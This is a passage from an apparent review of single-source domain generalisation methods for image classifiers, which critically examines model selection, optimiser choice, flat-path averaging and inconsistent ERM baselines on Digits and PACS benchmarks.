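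A researcher with several source domains can hold out a whole domain for validation, for example by training on photographs and cartoons and validating on art paintings, but this isn't possible with a single source domain.

### Tuning on the target domains

Choosing settings by target accuracy inflates the published score even when the settings make no difference. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and their scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, as M-ADA's do on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. The best of the ten scores will on average be about 1.8 points too high, which is more than the 1.4 points M-ADA gained from meta-learning on this benchmark. Rerunning the chosen setting with new random seeds removes this bias, but the setting may still suit these targets better than it suits other targets.

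Qiao and colleagues set M-ADA's number of simulated domains to 3 and the weight of its reward to 2,000 "according to the best classification accuracy". In the main text, they don't say which images they measured this accuracy on or describe a validation split. They seem most likely to have used target images, because the only accuracy they define for Digits is on unseen domains. Small networks also get about 99% of MNIST images right, so accuracy on MNIST would leave little room for the clear peak they report at three domains. If they did tune on the targets, M-ADA's 59.49% on Digits is somewhat too high, though tuning two settings probably doesn't explain the whole 4.9-point lead over GUD.

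### Validating on transformed source images

Efthymiadis and colleagues propose a validation set that imitates a change of domain. They take 76 transformations from a software library and sort them into ten groups, including blur, colour, contrast, geometry and weather. They then make ten altered copies of each held-out source image, using one randomly drawn transformation from each group. They make this set once and score every model on it.

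In the example with three models, the transformed photographs might give accuracies of 70% for A, 79% for B and 82% for C. The researcher would then choose C, which is 3 points worse than B on sketches but 10 points better than A. The validation accuracy only has to rank the models roughly correctly, and doesn't have to match the target accuracy.

If a method also trains on these transformations, its validation score is too high, so the group adds a two-fold procedure:

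1. Train with five of the ten groups of transformations and validate with the other five.
2. Swap the two halves, train again, and average the two validation scores.
3. Choose the settings with the best average and train the final model with all ten groups.

This roughly doubles the training time, and the validation score comes from models trained with only half of the transformations used for the final model.

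Efthymiadis and colleagues tested the idea on ERM, four published methods and their own method, which trains on edge maps as well as transformed images. Target accuracy had a strong positive correlation with accuracy on the transformed photographs, but a weak negative one with accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs, by which most of the methods wrongly appeared no better than ERM. Choosing by the transformed set instead of the ordinary one raised target accuracy by 22.2 points on PACS and by 7.3 on Mini-DomainNet, a collection of 126 classes in four styles. A version with only one altered copy per image also worked much better than ordinary validation, so the larger size of the transformed set does not explain the gain.

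They then trained more than 4,500 models to measure what better selection is worth. For each dataset and network, they chose a learning rate and a variant of their method by each kind of validation. The last column shows the result of choosing by target accuracy, which serves as an upper limit (target accuracy in %):

| Dataset and network | Ordinary validation | Transformed validation | Chosen on the targets |
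|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 51.75 | 65.85 | 66.19 |
| PACS, vision transformer | 68.70 | 74.48 | 75.68 |
| Mini-DomainNet, ResNet-18 | 52.98 | 57.35 | 57.89 |
| Mini-DomainNet, AlexNet | 39.82 | 48.85 | 49.10 |
| NICO++, ResNet-18 | 26.86 | 29.12 | 29.12 |
| Digits, LeNet | 72.51 | 82.61 | 83.83 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-50 | 78.73 | 93.56 | 94.47 |

On average, transformed validation raises accuracy from 55.9% to 64.5%, the 15.4% relative gain that the group reports. Choosing on the target data gives 65.2%, only 0.7 points more. The result on Camelyon17 is the most encouraging because the shift there is a real change of hospital. Ordinary validation selected plain training on that dataset and lost almost 15 points.

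However, every candidate in this experiment was either plain training or a variant of the group's own method. Many of the variants train on edge maps or library transformations and do far better than plain training on these targets, so selecting them gives a large gain. Choosing between methods of similar quality would probably give a smaller gain than 15.4%. The validation images also come from the same library that some variants train on. The two-fold procedure prevents the same transformation from appearing in both training and validation, but a model trained on half of a library may still have an advantage on the other half.

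Choosing the learning rate by transformed validation gained 1.0 point (1.6% relative) over ordinary validation. Even choosing it on the targets would have gained only 1.6 points. A bad learning rate also lowers accuracy on the source, so source images are a reasonable guide for choosing it. Across three versions of the method and seven combinations of dataset and network, transformed validation chose a slightly worse learning rate than ordinary validation in 6 of 21 cases.

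The weight of the edge-map loss affects generalisation more directly, and choosing it with transformed validation gained 2.3 points (3.9%). Transformed validation did no worse than ordinary validation in any of the 21 cases, and in one case on PACS it raised accuracy from 35.8% to 57.1%. So transformed validation helps most with settings that trade source accuracy against robustness, which are also the settings that single-source methods add to ERM.

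Transformed validation can detect a weakness only if at least one of its 76 transformations exposes it. It also would not help with the tomato farms, where identical images have opposite labels.

### The effect of the optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Papers usually treat it as a technical detail, but it can change target accuracy as much as a specialised method does. Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, trained the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 by ERM with four optimisers. They used each domain in turn as the only source, selected models by ordinary source validation, and averaged the accuracy on the other domains (in %):

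| Optimiser | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 49.5 | 60.4 | 45.9 | 22.8 | 44.7 |
| Adam | 64.3 | 56.2 | 50.7 | 33.5 | 51.2 |
| SAM | 57.7 | 66.7 | 59.2 | 26.8 | 52.6 |
| GENIE | 69.5 | 69.9 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 58.5 |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is designed to find weights whose loss stays low when they change a little. It moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights, so each update takes two gradient computations.

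GENIE is the group's own optimiser. It builds on the one-step generalisation ratio, which divides the drop in loss that an update causes on fresh data by the drop it causes on the training data. Weights with noisy gradients lower this ratio, because much of their movement fits accidents of the training sample. For each weight, GENIE keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, so the gradient's variance is $\sigma^2=v-m^2$. Apart from the learning rate and a correction early in training, the step is

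$$-\,m\cdot\frac{m^2}{v}\cdot\tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The fraction is close to 1 for a steady gradient and close to 0 for a noisy one. The last factor also shrinks as the variance grows. For example, if one weight has an average gradient of 1 and a variance of 4, and another has an average gradient of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, SGD moves the first ten times as far as the second. GENIE moves them by 0.049 and 0.050, so the steady weight has about as much influence as the noisy one. GENIE also adds random noise to the steps and randomly skips some.

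The theory doesn't cover unseen domains. The "fresh data" in the ratio come from the same distribution as the training data, so a high ratio indicates that a model overfits less to a sample, but doesn't indicate that it depends less on the source domain. Cho and colleagues conjecture that balanced updates improve generalisation.

The choice of optimiser has a large effect, and the best choice depends on the dataset. Adam scores 14.8 points higher than SGD on PACS but 4.2 points lower on VLCS. On Office-Home, switching from Adam to SAM adds 8.5 points. For comparison, PAPT, which generates new training images with a diffusion model, gained 7.5 points over its own ERM baseline on Office-Home.

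The SGD scores are probably too low, though. In experiments with three source domains, the group's own SGD runs reached 69.8% on PACS and 51.3% on Office-Home, but the scores it quotes from another group under the same protocol are 79.9% and 68.5%. Most of GENIE's 13.8-point lead over SGD could therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline. For Adam, the corresponding gaps are zero on PACS and four points on Office-Home, so GENIE's 7.3-point lead over Adam is more credible.

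The same experiments give a rough idea of how noisy the scores are. Cho and colleagues also combined each optimiser with CORAL, a multi-source method that penalises differences between the feature statistics of the source domains. With one source there are no differences to penalise, so CORAL should be the same as ERM. The scores with and without CORAL are identical for Adam and SGD, but for GENIE they are 56.4% and 58.6% on Office-Home and 36.7% and 36.0% on Terra. If the two versions are the same algorithm, a difference of two points between methods may be noise.

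On PACS, GENIE's advantage over Adam also depends on the source domain. GENIE leads by 10.2 points when trained on sketches, 9.8 on cartoons and only 1.1 on art paintings, and it trails by 0.6 on photographs. Even the lead on sketches is uncertain, because GENIE's result has a reported spread of 5.2 points and Adam's has no reported spread.

### Accuracy that changes during training

Target accuracy can also fall while a model appears to improve on the source. Cho and colleagues trained models on three PACS styles for 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 updates and tested them on the fourth. With the Adam optimiser, accuracy on art paintings was 86.2% after the two shorter runs and 80.2% after the longest. They kept the model with the best source validation score from each run, so the one from the longest run presumably scored at least as well on the source as the others, despite being six points worse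 on paintings.

On VLCS, Adam's scores are identical at all three training lengths, probably because the same early model had the best source validation score each time.

The length of training also affects comparisons between methods. Between 5,000 and 15,000 updates, GENIE's average on PACS fell from 88.4% to 86.9% while SGD's rose from 69.8% to 75.8%, which cut GENIE's lead from 18.6 points to 11.1. Neither length is the correct one for the comparison, and a researcher without target data cannot tell which optimiser has passed its best point.

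These runs used three source domains. A learner with only one has even less information, since it has no held-out domain on which to check for a falling score. Transformed validation might detect such a fall, but Efthymiadis and colleagues used it to choose methods and settings, and fixed the number of epochs (passes through the data) for each dataset.

### Flat paths between models

SAM tests for flatness around one set of weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Domain Generalization via Path Flatness-Aware Optimization of Loss Landscapes*, instead look for a whole path of weights with low source loss, and average models along it. Their method, PFO, trains two networks with different random seeds. It also subtracts a small margin from the score of the correct class during training, 0.2 for one network and 0.25 for the other, so that the two learn different boundaries between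 classes. PFO then joins their weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ by a curve:

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2w_1+2t(1-t)\,c+t^2w_2$$

The curve runs from $w_1$ at $t=0$ to $w_2$ at $t=1$, and the control point $c$ determines how it bends. At each update, PFO draws a random $t$, measures the source loss of a network with weights $\phi(t)$, and adjusts the curve to reduce that loss. The final model is the average of $w_1$, $w_2$ and the midpoint $\phi(0.5)$.

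PFO uses a curve because the loss can be high on the straight line between two good networks, but the final average moves most of the way back to that line. For example, if a network has two weights, with $w_1=(0,0)$, $w_2=(4,0)$ and $c=(2,4)$, the midpoint of the curve is $(2,2)$ and the midpoint of the straight line is $(2,0)$. The final model is at $(2,\,0.67)$, two thirds of the way from the curve to the line. PFO's training lowers the loss along the curve, not at this point, so a flat path does not guarantee a low loss for the final model.

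The theoretical argument has another gap. Wang and colleagues bound the target loss by three terms: the highest source loss near the final weights, a sampling term, and half the total variation distance between source and target. Flatness can reduce only the first term. The distance does not depend on the weights, and it is at its maximum for MNIST and SVHN.

On Digits, PFO averages 76.29% without added transformations. With the transformations of Efthymiadis and colleagues, it reaches 82.09%, slightly below their own method's 82.61%. On this benchmark, therefore, combining the flat path with the best existing training images brings no visible improvement.

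### An ERM baseline under another name

The table with these scores lists ERM at 49.29%, the same figure as in the M-ADA paper. Wang and colleagues also tested a dozen newer baselines under a common set-up, and these scored between 64% and 76%. One of them, VREx, is a version of risk extrapolation that penalises differences between group losses. Undivided MNIST is a single group, so VREx is the same as ERM here, but it scores 69.98%.

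Unless the group divided MNIST in some way, the VREx score is in effect a new ERM result, 20.7 points above the ERM score in the same table. Differences in training could explain much of the gap. Qiao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 32 images, while Wang and colleagues give 0.001 and 128 for Digits. Image transformations may also have contributed. PFO leads the copied ERM score by 27 points, but it leads VREx by only 6.3. It leads IADA, the strongest of the newer baselines, by 0.3 points, and the table includes no measure of spread.

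This resembles DomainBed's 2020 finding that no specialised method clearly beat well-tuned ERM when there were several source domains. The evidence for a single source is less systematic but suggests something similar. If VREx's score is an ERM score, ERM with newer settings scores 10.5 points higher on Digits than M-ADA's published result. Much of the apparent progress on Digits since 2018 could therefore come from better training of the same small networks. M-ADA's simulated domains may still be useful, since M-ADA might also improve with the newer settings.

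This explanation does not account for every gain. Choi and colleagues, and Volpi and Murino, still found large gains on Digits when they compared random transformations with ERM in their own set-ups. Because each comparison used the same network and settings, these gains do not depend on a copied baseline.

### PACS by source domain

PACS allows a comparison between adversarial, meta-learning and random methods with the same kind of network. Efthymiadis and colleagues collected results for a ResNet-18 trained on one style and tested on the other three, mostly from other papers. The selection below includes CADA, an adversarial method that pushes training examples away from the centre of their class. M-ADA has no entry. Each column names the source domain (average target accuracy in %):

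| Method | Type | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Baseline | 68.80 | 70.00 | 38.90 | 39.40 | 54.30 |
| GUD | Adversarial | 72.43 | 71.97 | 44.63 | 45.73 | 58.70 |
| CADA | Adversarial | 76.33 | 79.08 | 56.65 | 61.59 | 68.41 |
| Meta-causal learning | Meta-learning | 77.13 | 80.14 | 59.60 | 62.55 | 69.86 |
| Repeated random convolutions | Random | 76.98 | 78.54 | 62.89 | 57.11 | 68.88 |
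| Edge maps and library transformations | Random | 80.67 ± 0.4 | 76.53 ± 1.1 | 65.85 ± 0.5 | 58.41 ± 1.3 | 70.37 ± 0.5 |

(The original table appears to have the photo and sketch scores of CADA and meta-causal learning the wrong way round. The order here agrees with the group's separate results for photographs and, for meta-causal learning, with the figures of Chen and colleagues.)

The top four averages lie within two points of each other. The best method leads meta-causal learning by 0.5 points, which is no more than its own spread, and the other rows include no spread figure. The ranking also changes with the source. Edge maps and library transformations lead by 3.5 points with art as the source and by 3.0 with photographs, but they trail meta-causal learning by 3.6 points with cartoons and 4.1 with sketches. All four gaps are larger than the spread in the last row, so random variation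 in that method's runs is unlikely to explain them.

However, differences between laboratories, which may train the same architecture differently, could explain them. The published ERM averages for a ResNet-18 on PACS range from 46.60% in the PAPT ablation to 63.15% in the experiments of Choi and colleagues, a gap of 16.6 points without any specialised method. With photographs as the source, the ERM score of 38.90% in the table is even lower than the 46.39% that Efthymiadis and colleagues list for AlexNet, an older and generally weaker network.

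How GUD compares with ERM on PACS depends on which ERM baseline is used. The same GUD score of 58.70% is 4.4 points above ERM in this table but 4.5 points below ERM in the table of Choi and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also found a gain, but it is based on inconsistent scores. It is therefore unclear from this evidence whether GUD helps on PACS.

The benefit of varied image transformations is much better established. Chen and colleagues, Cugu and colleagues, and Efthymiadis and colleagues each added them to ordinary training in their own set-up and gained 12 to 15 points on PACS. These gains are several times the largest run-to-run spread in these experiments, which is 2.8 points.

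The effect of the source domain is just as clear. Every method in the table scores above 68% when trained on art or cartoons and below 66% when trained on photographs or sketches. Even the method with the highest average scores 22 points lower when trained on sketches than on art, a much larger gap than the one between it and the next-best methods. The photo column deserves the most weight as a test of single-source learning, because Efthymiadis and colleagues consider the other three invalid for networks pretrained on ImageNet's photographs.
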